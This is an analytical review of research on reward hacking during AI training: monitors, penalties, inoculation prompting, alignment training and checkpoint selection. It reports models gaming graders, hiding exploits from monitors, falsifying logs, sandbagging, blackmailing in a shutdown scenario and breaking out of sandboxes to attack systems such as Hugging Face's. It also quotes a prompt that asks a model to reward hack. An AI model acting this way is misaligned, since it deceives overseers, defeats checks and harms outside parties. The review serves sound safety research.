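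A monitor's accuracy before training did not reliably predict how well it would perform during training. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy and random errors performed as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. A real monitor's errors follow a pattern, and training rewards whatever the monitor misses. Four AI judges scored about the same on a fixed test, but the more capable ones held up better during training.

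The strength of the penalty is also hard to set. Small or rare penalties did not stop the hacking. With the largest penalty, which was scaled by the monitor's score, 40% of runs collapsed into producing only wrong answers. Wong and colleagues recommend flagging generously, using stronger judges and including easier problems. Changes of this kind reduced sycophancy in a medical chat task to the level of a model trained without the loophole. They also stopped a model from inventing facts in biographies when the monitor was an AI judge, but helped little when it was a probe. No method in the study removed reward hacking completely without reducing performance, and the researchers do not regard monitoring as a substitute for careful task design.

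### Penalties, screening and repair under one detector

Lu and colleagues used the same detector for all three approaches, so differences in detection do not explain the results. After training, they tested each model on 120 new tasks whose loopholes were still open.

| Response to a flagged attempt | Exploits during training | Exploits on new tasks | New tasks solved in eight tries |
|---|---|---|---|
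| None | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Penalise the attempt | 0.14% | 0.0% | 38.3% |
| Discard the attempt | 0.23% | 0.1% | 40.0% |
| Discard the whole task | 44.6% | 89.4% | 21.7% |
| Repair the environment | 0.06% | 0.0% | 46.7% |

Penalising flagged attempts, discarding them and repairing the environments all nearly eliminated exploits, but differed mainly in how much the model learned. The detector mistook some slow but correct programs for exploits, and under the penalty these programs lost their reward more than ten times as often as real exploits did. Discarding flagged attempts left the model with nothing to learn from in 18% of groups of attempts. Repairing the environments kept the hard tasks in use and made the model solve them properly.

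Discarding whole tasks did more harm than good. The model made 16 attempts at a task at a time, and one false alarm among them was enough to remove the task. By step 55 only five of the 256 tasks were left, and the model had learned to exploit those.

Few of the study's 20 runs repeat a setting, so the table does not show how much results would vary between identical runs. The gap in tasks solved between repair and discarding attempts is the least certain (p = 0.04). Because the model had imitated 3,000 examples of reward hacking before the run, it was unusually ready to exploit its grader. A team that had filtered out such examples might see smaller differences.

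Timing mattered more than the choice between these methods. In a further run, the researchers began repairing the environments from a checkpoint that already exploited its training tasks in 88% of attempts. Exploits in training fell to zero within two steps, but after 80 steps the model still exploited new tasks with open loopholes in 85.7% of attempts. This is direct evidence that a low exploit count in training, such as Anthropic's for Mythos 5.1, may reflect well-repaired tasks even if the model would still exploit open loopholes elsewhere.

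### What developers penalise now

The Qwen Team uses a monitor during reinforcement learning because repairs did not stop its model from searching for solutions. The monitor examines the model's commands, the websites and files it opens, and the code it submits, and reduces the reward for suspicious parts. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer checks recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the team adds them to the monitor's list.

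On three public coding benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed by a flagged shortcut averaged 28.57% after training without the monitor and 0.56% after training with it. The share that passed without a flagged shortcut rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The overall pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so a developer that looked only at test scores would have preferred the model that cheated more. These figures may overstate the monitor's benefit, because the same monitor penalised shortcuts during training and counted them afterwards, so any exploit it missed counts as a clean pass.

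OpenAI found in March 2025 that penalising a model for exploits it discusses in its visible reasoning can teach it to hide them while continuing to use them. Xiaomi and the Qwen Team instead base their penalties on evidence of what the model did, such as opening a published fix. Lu and colleagues' results support this approach. When they used a penalty from an AI judge that read both the model's reasoning and its code, exploits occurred in 39.6% of attempts, slightly more often than with no intervention.

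### Inoculation prompting

A team could also tell the model not to cheat. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that this delayed and reduced reward hacking in four models but did not prevent it. In Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic game, a prohibition suppressed exploits quickly, but a strict version reduced the true success rate to zero and a milder one held it near 40%.

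In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that exploits are allowed, or even ask for them, and remove this text from the prompt before the model is used. One prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes the run as partly a test of the environments and includes the instruction "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity". It also describes reward hacking as helpful, aligned behaviour in this case.

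Permission helps because a model learns what to do in response to a particular prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model exploits a loophole in 1% of attempts after an ordinary request and in 60% when the prompt asks it to. If the team trains it on ordinary requests and the exploit keeps earning reward, training may push the 1% towards 100%, teaching the model to cheat when nobody has asked it to. If the prompt asks for exploits, training only has to push the 60% towards 100%, and what the model learns is largely tied to that request. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes this as cutting the link between the flawed part of the training reward and the model's behaviour in use. Permission may also make the model less likely to learn to break instructions in general, because an exploit that the developer has asked for doesn't break any.

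The method needs no monitor and is not meant to stop exploits during training. In the arithmetic game, Khalifa and colleagues described the loophole in the prompt and told the model that using it would pass the test. Two Qwen models then exploited it in nearly 100% of training attempts. When the researchers removed that text, the same models hardly used the loophole. But a model that spends its training using a loophole gets little practice at the puzzle. True success fell early in training and only partly recovered in the run where the researchers tracked it, whereas with penalties it kept improving.

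Protection was weaker and less consistent in the 2025 benchmark. Some runs with an inoculation prompt had low exploit rates in later tests, but others learned the exploit almost completely. The prompt that protected best described the loophole and reduced coding performance the most. The two results are consistent if an inoculation prompt works best when it describes the exploit. That would limit its use, because a team that can describe a loophole can often repair it. General permission covers exploits that nobody has found yet, but seems to protect less reliably.

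Inoculation leaves the habit in the model, and a prompt similar to the one used in training can bring it back. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on simple Python problems with solutions hard-coded to pass the tests. Without inoculation, the model hard-coded 96% of its solutions to new problems. With inoculation and some clean examples, it hard-coded about 5%. When the researchers gave the inoculated model the training prompt again, or a close variant, the rate rose to 76%, compared with 32% for the original model given the same prompts.

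Africa and Holmes replace the English permission with an invented token, which they train to stand for the unwanted behaviour and delete before release so that no user can type it. With this method, the same model hard-coded about 4% of solutions normally and 30% when asked to in English, close to the original model. The method worked less well on a Gemma model, which still hard-coded 74% of solutions when asked, though the original Gemma had done so 97% of the time. It failed for sycophancy and harassment. Africa and Holmes conclude that the method hides the behaviour instead of deleting it. These experiments all used fine-tuning on fixed examples, so they do not show how well the token would work in reinforcement learning.

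Anthropic has also tested inoculation in production reinforcement learning. According to Africa and Holmes, it used the method in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. A developer that trains this way should expect many exploits in its training transcripts. Someone who compared those transcripts with the released model's record would see far fewer exploits after release, and might credit alignment training or a better choice of checkpoint. In the arithmetic game, deleting a few sentences from the prompt cut the exploit rate from nearly 100% to almost zero, with no change to the weights.

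## What alignment training changes and what it leaves

No method prevents every exploit during reinforcement learning, so a developer has to assume that its model has learned some by the time alignment training takes effect. Alignment training can greatly improve such a model's behavior, even on tasks unlike those it was trained on. But it improves some kinds of behavior much more than others, and later capabilities training can undo part of the improvement. A reward-seeking model might also get through alignment training just by learning what the new grader rewards.

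### How exploits spread to other misconduct

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), tested whether learning to exploit coding graders changes a model in other ways. The researchers trained models on factual material about reward hacks, then used reinforcement learning on exploitable tasks. According to a summary in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, an OpenAI study by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), the models reliably learned to exploit the grader. At about the same point in training, they began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts to sabotage safety work. The timing suggests that learning the exploits caused the wider change.

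The factual material may have contributed too. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training on documents discussing Claude's tendency to reward hack could raise or lower that tendency, even though the documents never demonstrated an exploit. The researchers describe this work as preliminary.

The developer's instructions about exploits also affect how far the misconduct spreads. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that forbidding exploits increased the misconduct in Anthropic's experiments, while permitting them reduced it. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, blatant misalignment almost disappeared when the researchers told the model that reward hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. When a forbidden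 exploit still earns reward, training probably reinforces disobedience as well as the exploit.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2026) used large-scale reinforcement learning to train a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that they knew to be exploitable. They consider the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, a plausible stand-in for what Anthropic might have trained if it had not worked to prevent reward hacking. In simulated security tests, Hacker-Opus broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked third-party systems to get an answer key. The checkpoint it started from never made an unauthorised attack.

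Hacker-Opus appeared aligned on tests that had no clear grader or where misconduct would not have earned a high reward. The researchers found no sign of self-preservation or research sabotage, so the misconduct was narrower than in the 2025 study. It was also harder to detect, because standard safety tests could still catch the 2025 models, according to IBTimes UK, while Qi and colleagues say that ordinary tests of conduct give little indication that Hacker-Opus is misaligned. A developer relying on such tests could conclude that its alignment training had worked when the model would still cheat if a grader rewarded it.

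OpenAI's o3 did not change as the 2025 models did. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI gave it some of the same tests during its capabilities training, including one about its goals, and found no misaligned answers. Since o3 had rarely exploited its graders successfully in that part of training, this fits the idea that rewarded exploits cause the wider change. But its late checkpoint falsified logs in most runs of another test, so its answers about its goals did not reliably predict its actions.

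### Why training on conversations did not cover agent tasks

Anthropic saw a similar gap between talk and action in its Claude 4 models. In one fictional scenario, a model handling a company's email learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to alignment training that consisted almost entirely of conversations without tool use. That training had been enough for models used mainly for conversation, but not for models that act through software. The researchers think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AI systems that behave badly.

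Two experiments support this explanation. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good conduct was tied partly to the Claude character. In the other, the researchers added tool descriptions and longer, more varied instructions to some of the alignment training conversations. The model then improved faster on tests of agent behaviour, even though the users' requests stayed the same and the tools were useless for answering them.

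The researchers think capabilities training is less likely to have taught Claude 4 to behave this way, partly because behavior kept improving when they continued reinforcement learning. However, that experiment used tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it provides little evidence about the effect of coding tasks with exploitable graders.

Training directly on agent tasks was not enough either. The researchers generated scenarios like the ones in their tests and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant resisted temptation. They then tried responses in which the assistant also reasoned about the ethics of the situation, and finally data in which the model advises a user facing a dilemma. The table shows how often the resulting models blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime, averaged over three tests.

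| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning and more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data consisted entirely of conversations, so conversations can improve how a model acts as an agent. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, a Claude model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's written account of the character it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate of misaligned actions rose to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from the reasons for good conduct than from examples of it.

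The advice data also improved the model's results on a broader audit of conduct, where it did better than the models trained on scenarios resembling the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone afterwards, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Training on scenarios that resemble a test also makes the test less useful as a warning.

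These methods address misconduct in ethical dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe the methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. In general, success on one conduct test does not imply success on another. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of conduct tests, the average rank correlation between two tests was only 0.107, where 1 would mean both tests ranked the models in the same order. A model could become much more honest in conversation and still add the special case for February 2024 to its leap-year repair.

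### Teaching o3 and o4-mini to reason from principles

OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to teach reasons more directly. They trained versions of o3 and the smaller o4-mini to read a short list of principles and reason from it before acting, a method called deliberative alignment. The principles forbid deception and covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. The model must also report violations, and if it cannot comply, it must refuse and raise the problem with people. The principles allow no exceptions, even for a good goal.

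The researchers tested the models in more than 180 environments that other researchers had built independently of the training tasks. Covert actions fell about thirty-fold in both models, from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Covert actions overlap with reward hacking, but a model that adds the special case for February 2024 has exploited the tests even if it tells the user, and it acts covertly only if it hides the special case. These figures therefore don't measure how much exploits fell.

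Training helped less on prompts that resembled ordinary use. On conversations representative of OpenAI's real traffic, including requests where a model might falsely claim to have fixed a user's code, deception fell by a little more than half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. The two measures use different methods, so the results are not directly comparable. OpenAI does not fully understand why the improvement was smaller.

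After the anti-scheming training, the models became more aware of being evaluated, which may partly explain why they behaved better in the artificial tests. To test this, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Removing thoughts about being evaluated made covert actions more common, and adding such thoughts made them rarer. Recognising a test therefore caused some of the good behaviour, though the experiment does not show how much of the thirty-fold drop it explains.

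### Rewarding good conduct in 5% of training

A model can also learn good conduct during capabilities training. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing power. One received OpenAI's standard mixture of reinforcement learning tasks. The other received the same mixture, but with 5% of the data replaced by conversations that rewarded 15 "beneficial traits", such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. The conversations covered 12 subjects, including health, law and engineering, and each had its own marking criteria.

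The second model scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher across 53 tests that the researchers had not used to design the training, and it scored higher on 44 of them. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant. The improvements included less reward hacking. In one example, a user asked how to improve a classifier when the tests required only a high accuracy score. The standard model suggested making the evaluation function return a fixed number, while the second model suggested training a better classifier.

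To test how far the effect could spread, the researchers trained another model in which the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. Although none of this data involved programming, the model's score on impossible coding tasks, which can be passed only by exploiting the tests, rose from 0.136 to 0.400 (higher means less reward hacking). If that score is the share of runs without an exploit, the model still exploited its tests 60% of the time. Overall, it improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and the average gain across all 19 was 11.3 points.

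In a further experiment, the researchers kept the conversations from the first but rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions instead of beneficial traits. On ten representative tests, this produced no significant improvement over the standard mixture, whereas rewarding the traits improved results on seven. The gains therefore depended on what the grader rewarded, not just on the subjects of the conversations.

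The model became more cautious. It refused 23.9% of requests on the conduct tests, compared with 13.2% for the standard model, and refusals in everyday conversation rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But refusals do not explain most of the gains. In cases where neither model refused, the scores still improved on 19 of 20 tests. The model's programming score also rose, from 23.4% to 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of realistic software tasks.

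The study measured reward hacking after training, on separate tests, so it does not show how often either model exploited the coding tasks during its own training. It also does not show whether 5% would be enough if many of the graders in the training mixture were exploitable.

### Why the order of training matters

If a developer runs capabilities training before alignment training, the model may already be a reward-seeker when alignment training begins. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during its capabilities training. In the discussion below *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, one of the researchers says that the checkpoint from late in that run also reasoned explicitly about reward in environments built for the anti-scheming training. A model like this could treat each alignment task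 as another grader to satisfy.

Capabilities training after alignment training can also cause problems. The anti-scheming researchers gave their trained o4-mini more capabilities training and repeated a test in which doing well would have an unwelcome consequence for the model, such as losing some of its abilities. Deliberate underperformance rose from none of 600 samples to 14. If the two versions underperformed equally often, the chance that all 14 cases would come from the same version would be about 1 in 8,000 (2 × 0.5^14).

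None of the 14 samples mentioned the written principles. In many of them, the model tried to work out how the test would be scored and wrongly concluded that the developers wanted a low score. An AI classifier found this kind of reasoning about 12 percentage points more often on this test after the extra training. The average increase across all the tests was smaller but statistically significant. The model had sometimes reasoned this way before the extra training, so the anti-scheming training had not eliminated the habit. The researchers left this analysis out of their final paper because they had not had time to check it thoroughly.

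Good conduct can survive later training that does not reward bad conduct. Kutasov and colleagues trained a smaller Claude model on synthetic documents about Anthropic's constitution, then used reinforcement learning to train it on harmlessness tasks. The model kept its advantage over one trained without the documents throughout the reinforcement learning. But in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, where the later coding tasks rewarded exploits, earlier character training did not prevent reward hacking. The results may differ because of what the later tasks rewarded, although the two studies also used different models and methods.

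Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned their beneficial-traits model to give bad medical advice, and did the same to a version that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. On a test of general misalignment, the beneficial-traits model's score fell by 0.08 and the other version's by 0.36. The beneficial-traits model's behavior outside medicine therefore worsened much less, but the comparison does not show whether the traits or reinforcement learning in general protected it.

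Mixing the two kinds of training, as in the 5% experiment, avoids having to choose an order. None of these studies trained the same model on the same tasks in both orders, so there is no good estimate of how much the order alone contributes. The results suggest that if a developer starts a new version by giving a released model more capabilities training, some of the misconduct may return in checkpoints that only the developer's staff use.

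### Could a reward-seeker pass alignment training unchanged?

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to the score its behaviour earns, whatever the reason for the behaviour. Suppose a reward-seeking model falsifies a log during alignment training and loses reward. The update might make it care more about accurate records, or it might only teach it that this grader penalises falsified logs. Both changes lead to the same behaviour on similar tasks, so they earn the same reward. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that the second change may be easier for a model that already reasons about graders, because it only has to adjust its expectation of what they reward.

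Results from o3's late checkpoint show how large an improvement this could produce. The checkpoint broke its promise not to use a restricted tool in 87% of runs when it believed that the grader rewarded completion and in 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. If q is the share of situations in which it holds the second belief, then:

```
broken promises = q × 9% + (1 − q) × 87%
```

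If alignment training raised q from 10% to 95% (invented figures), broken promises would fall from 79% to 13%. The model would look much more honest, but it would still do whatever it thought the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues warn that this honesty might not last if the oversight changed or the model realised nobody was checking.

Several results fit this objection. Adding or removing thoughts about evaluation in the anti-scheming models' reasoning changed the models' behavior. In the released o3, alignment training had hardly reduced reasoning about graders on the impossible coding task. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) provides more general evidence from small, artificial experiments on models that had learned narrow misconduct. Mixing in other training data, training the model further afterwards, and inoculation prompting often removed the misconduct from standard tests, but it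 returned at a lower rate when the prompt contained cues from the original bad examples.

The health-only experiment is some of the best evidence suggesting that alignment training changes a model's behavior broadly. The model's score on the coding tests nearly tripled, showing that it exploited them less often, which it would have had little reason to do if it had learned only what a health grader likes. A reward-seeking model could still have produced this result if it had inferred from the health conversations that OpenAI's graders value honesty in general. The study did not test that possibility.

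Evidence from real use is less clear. Of the 53 tests in the beneficial-traits study, 16 used privacy-protected data from real traffic. The model with the trait training did better on 14 of them, so it cannot have been responding only to the artificial style of a benchmark. But its average gain on the 16 was 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Real prompts may have left less room for improvement, or they may have contained fewer signs that the model was being graded. Jagadeesh and colleagues do not rule out evaluation awareness as a partial cause.

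Researchers who have worked with o3 disagree less than they seem to. In discussing the toy environment, one researcher accepts that production training may have reduced reward hacking "mostly" for the right reasons, but argues that the training did not eliminate it.

The researcher also thinks it is impossible to tell why o3's late checkpoint sought reward. A high score may have been its final goal or a means of protecting another goal. Asking the model does not help, because questions that touch on reward set off long reasoning about what the questioner wants to hear. The researcher doubts that o3 was pursuing a hidden long-term goal, mainly because it was not very capable at long tasks, but this reason will become weaker as models improve.

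The contrastive documents that Højmark and colleagues used on o3's checkpoints could help test the objection. A developer could take checkpoints of a model from before and after alignment training, use such documents to give two copies of each checkpoint opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards, and compare how often each copy breaks its promises. If alignment training had changed only the model's beliefs, the two copies of the later checkpoint should still differ by about the 78 points that separated o3's. If it had strengthened the model's motivation to keep promises, that difference should shrink, with both copies mostly keeping them.

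## Which version is released, and how unreleased versions are tested and used

Alignment training is only one reason a released model might exploit its graders less often than earlier versions did. The developer also chooses which version to release, partly by testing for this behaviour. Before release, staff and testers use the model for different tasks than the public does, often with fewer safeguards and closer monitoring. The choice of version and the differences in use could each make the public model look better even if alignment training had changed nothing.

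### Choosing a checkpoint

Developers start selecting among versions of a model long before they decide which one to release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from February 2026, during the reinforcement learning of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also kept adding disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits, changed the training environments and resumed. The discarded checkpoints therefore probably exploited their graders more than the version that partners later received.

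This works only if the developer notices a fault in time. Anthropic did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to reward hack until late in training.

A developer choosing among several finished candidates relies on test scores, which depend partly on luck. Suppose five candidates would all exploit the grader in 10% of tasks, and the developer tests each on 100 tasks. Their scores will scatter around 10% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points (the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 / 100). The lowest of the five scores will be about 6.6% on average. If the developer releases that candidate and publishes its score, the public model will seem to exploit the grader about a third less often than the others. On 100 new tasks, its score would average 10%.

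If the candidates really do differ, part of the improvement is real. When both the true rates and the noise roughly follow a bell curve, that part is:

```
real share of the improvement = V_true / (V_true + V_noise)
```

Here V_true is the variance of the candidates' true rates, and V_noise is the variance from testing on a limited number of tasks. If both standard deviations are 3 points, the best of five candidates scores about 4.9 points below the average, but its true rate is only about 2.5 points below. Testing each candidate on 1,000 tasks instead of 100 raises the share of this gap that is real from 50% to about 91%. The developer could also publish results from a test it didn't use to choose the candidate.

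Anthropic takes some precautions of this kind. It says that, with marked exceptions, its alignment tests for Mythos 5 do not use the tools, prompts or detailed scenarios from training. But it ran its automated audit regularly during Mythos Preview's training, so audit results could influence which version was kept.

Testing on more tasks would not help if the candidates differ in how often they recognise a test. If two candidates have the same habits, the one that recognises more tests can score much better. The developer would release that one, although the two might behave identically in real use.

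### Earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has disclosed more about the early versions of Mythos Preview than about those of most models. Staff got access to the first one on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the system card came out. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions. In one that is close to reward hacking, the model came across the exact answer to an estimation question by a forbidden method, then reasoned that its submission should not be too accurate. In another, the model carried out a request recklessly. A researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, and despite warnings to be careful, it stopped every similar evaluation that other staff were running.

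| Behaviour in internal use | Earlier versions | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Severe incidents | all of those observed | none observed |
| Getting round restrictions | under 0.01% of completions | still present, but less so |
| Planting flaws in software, then reporting them as discoveries | under 0.0002% of completions | no clear cases |
| Clear cover-ups | under one in a million coding transcripts | no clear cases |
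| Trying to manipulate an AI judge that kept rejecting its work | fewer than 10 cases | none found |

The differences probably reflect a real improvement, since Anthropic changed the training several times with these incidents in mind. But they also depend on how much staff used each version. If earlier versions did 90% of the work (an invented figure), they would account for about 90% of the incidents even if the final version were just as prone to them. The rarest behaviours are the hardest to compare. If a model hides what it did in one transcript in a million, it takes about three million transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Finding none in the final version is therefore weak evidence of improvement unless staff used it on that scale.

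The final version still took reckless shortcuts in many lower-stakes settings. In their feedback, staff most often said that it kept going after hitting an obstacle when it should have waited for a person.

Incidents inside a company can become more serious even as models misbehave less often per opportunity. All the versions of Mythos Preview that staff had used appeared less risky than the older Claude Opus 4.6 on every test that isolated a model's propensities. Anthropic attributes the greater danger to the model's capabilities and the new uses they made possible. It compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. Staff gave Mythos Preview more autonomy and access than earlier models and checked on it less often.

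Before giving staff access, Anthropic for the first time held an early version back from its internal coding agents for 24 hours while specialists ran about a dozen kinds of assessment. They found no coherent misaligned goals, although the model sometimes invented steps it had not completed or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs. They missed the most worrying behaviour, which staff discovered only through monitored use. Anthropic later said this was because its automated auditor struggled to imitate very long sessions, the worst behaviours were too rare to find without many transcripts, and a small group of testers could not match the variety of real work.

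There had been some warning during training, when the model tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes to download data that would give it a shortcut. Anthropic had seen this sort of reward hacking but did not know how it would carry over to real use.

### What Anthropic discloses about Mythos 5

Anthropic has published less about the early versions of Mythos 5. Pilot users complained more about those versions breaking explicit constraints than about later versions doing so, but Anthropic notes that some of the feedback does not match its own measurements. People may also have given the later versions different tasks.

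Claude Mythos Preview's review of the Mythos 5 assessment gives some idea of what the assessment leaves out. Mythos Preview judged the assessment fair but noted that it "does not narrate every issue" fixed during development. Mythos Preview also reported that staff had expected some of the regressions, which were likely side effects of decisions to improve other aspects of the model. The assessment does not explain those decisions. Anthropic considers the review "broadly reasonable", if slightly warmer than Mythos Preview's own list of possible concerns seemed to merit. The review provides some assurance about the final model, but it does not show how often earlier versions exploited their graders.

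### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how reward hacking by an unreleased model harmed another company. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' cybersecurity skills in an environment it believed was isolated from the internet. The models got out and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, largely because they were looking for solutions to the test. A highly capable research model, meant only for internal use, did most of this. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part.

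METR and Redwood Research investigated independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across the whole test, and that they then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. Agents had read online that the scorer checked how an answer was obtained as well as whether it was right, but OpenAI's version did not check how it was obtained, so much of this effort was pointless. As in the experiments on o3, the agents' behavior depended on what they believed about the grader, even when that belief was wrong.

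The conditions also differed greatly from public use. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, so even GPT-5.6 Sol was not running as customers use it. Some agents could reason for far longer than OpenAI's public products allow, and the more they reasoned, the more likely they were to join in. Many tasks may also have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

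After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. Its technical report describes preliminary experiments in which this behaviour could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions used in OpenAI's products instead of a lightweight research prompt. A gap that large can therefore appear without further training. But the test measures attacks on infrastructure, and product instructions might do less to prevent a less obvious exploit, such as the special case for February 2024.

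The internal model and GPT-5.6 Sol both ran with reduced safeguards, so the test conditions do not fully explain why the internal model did more. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents. During at least one training run that contributed to the model, complex cheating became more common and earned reward. This probably made the model more inclined to cheat, but it may also have done more because of how many attempts it made and how long it could reason.

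The technical report is also relevant to the forum post that treated the Hugging Face incident as possible evidence about GPT-6 Astra. A different internal model, from the same family as Astra, took part in a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI points out that this model's post-training, the stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour, differed from Astra's. The internal model's conduct is therefore weak evidence about Astra, the public model.

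### How closely developers look

Developers can search their own transcripts for misconduct that a customer might never notice. By the release of Mythos 5, Anthropic was monitoring most of its internal traffic, including transcripts from evaluations. A thorough search finds more exploits, which can make an internal version look worse than a public one that behaves the same way.

But OpenAI was not monitoring the models' reasoning in the evaluations that led to the July incident, though it was doing so in many of its large training runs and in most internal use of coding agents. OpenAI later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Anthropic had a similar gap in its monitoring, since it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact.

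Both companies then searched more widely. OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight, applied them to millions of past attempts, and found cheating in training that it had not known about. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers had a very large number of cases to investigate. That total depends on how many sessions the companies searched and what they counted as an incident, so it is not a rate. Comparing it with public use would require an equally thorough search of customers' sessions.

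### The pauses in summer 2026

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Anthropic confirms the pause, which covered only "higher-risk RL environments" for models not yet released. It followed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside evaluations. By 31 August, most reinforcement learning had resumed. Some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review, and others needed an updated version of the classifier Anthropic had built to detect escape attempts.

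OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold while the company did smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards.

An earlier stoppage at Anthropic had more to do with ordinary reward hacking. In April, the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems that included reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer. After such a clean-up, a new model may exploit its graders less than its predecessor did because the graders are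 better, even if both had the same alignment training.

### Why a lower public rate does not protect the developer

Choosing a better version for release protects the people who use that version, but not the staff who have already been using earlier ones. With Mythos Preview, every severe incident involved an earlier version. Some models are used internally with no plan to release them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one such model at Anthropic, which staff used "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. The published exploit rates for Mythos 5 do not apply to that model.

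Suppose a public model exploits 5% of the loopholes it meets and an internal model exploits 20%. If the internal model meets 10,000 loopholes in a year of staff work, it will exploit about 2,000. Improving the public model from 5% to 1% would not change that number. The consequences may also be worse inside the company, where a model can have access to research infrastructure and unpublished code.

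Exploits in internal work could also reach later public models. If a company trains a model on data generated by an unreleased one, the new model could learn the unreleased model's exploits unless the company filters them out. In Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic game, o4-mini's examples passed on its exploits through training data.

Keeping the strongest models inside the company would not remove these risks. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They say many employees at the two companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that people are debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. Anthropic responded, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow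 its releases. The sources are anonymous and the article gives no exploit rates, so it is evidence of serious concern among staff but does not measure a gap in exploit rates between internal and public models.

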